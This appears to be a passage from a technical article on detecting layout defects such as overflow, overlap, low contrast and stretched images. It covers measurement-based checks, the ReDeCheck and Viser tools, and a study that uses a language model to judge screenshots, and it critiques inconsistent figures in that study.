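| Heading under the gold bar | The vertical position of each box | 0 to 40 and 16 to 64 pixels |
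| Dialog title behind the header | The topmost element at the title's position | The header |
| Blue label on a blue button | The computed colours of the text and its background | A contrast of 1:1 |
| Stretched photograph of a shed | The width-to-height ratio of the file and of the displayed image | 1.78 and 1 |
| Image that failed to load | Its natural width | 0 |

Measurements can reveal cut-off text that isn't apparent in a screenshot. When `overflow-x: hidden` cuts off the end of the email address, a judge might mistake the visible part for the complete address. The content is still 396 pixels wide, so the program reports an overflow of 21 pixels.

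Each measurement also misses some defects. `scrollWidth` doesn't include content that extends past the left edge of the page, so for the centred row of tabs it would show an overflow of about 37 pixels on the right but not the equal amount on the left. To detect the left overflow, the program would have to check whether any element's left coordinate is negative.

A correct measurement may describe something harmless, such as the hidden slides of a working carousel. A heading's box normally spans the full width of its container, so a logo placed in the empty space at the end of the line overlaps the box without covering any text. Measuring the lines of text instead of the box avoids this false positive.

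The layout checker ReDeCheck compares a page with itself at different window widths. It records each element's position at many widths and works out which elements contain, adjoin or overlap each other in each range of widths. If a logo and a menu are side by side in wide windows but overlap below 400 pixels, ReDeCheck reports a collision. The developer doesn't have to describe the correct layout, because the wider version shows that the two elements should be apart.

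This method can report overlaps that nobody can see, so Althomali and colleagues built Viser. It takes the coordinates of the collisions that ReDeCheck finds and checks the pixels there to determine whether the overlap is visible.

In their split-screen study, Zhang and colleagues put numbered marks on the components in a screenshot and give the language model that judges it a list of each component's type, text and coordinates. The model can then refer to a component by its number instead of describing where it is. The marks also help it distinguish a badge that sits on an icon by design from a button that covers a label by mistake.

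The paper reports an F1 of 87.2% for covered components, but its figures are hard to reconcile. The system detected 1,063 cases, while people counted 1,638 across the two settings. If both counts cover the same screenshots, the system found at most 65% of the cases, and its F1 could not exceed about 79%. The paper also reports that, in split or folded windows, the system flagged 10.00% of the sound apps and missed 11.11% of the faulty ones. No division of 50 apps into sound and faulty ones gives both percentages.
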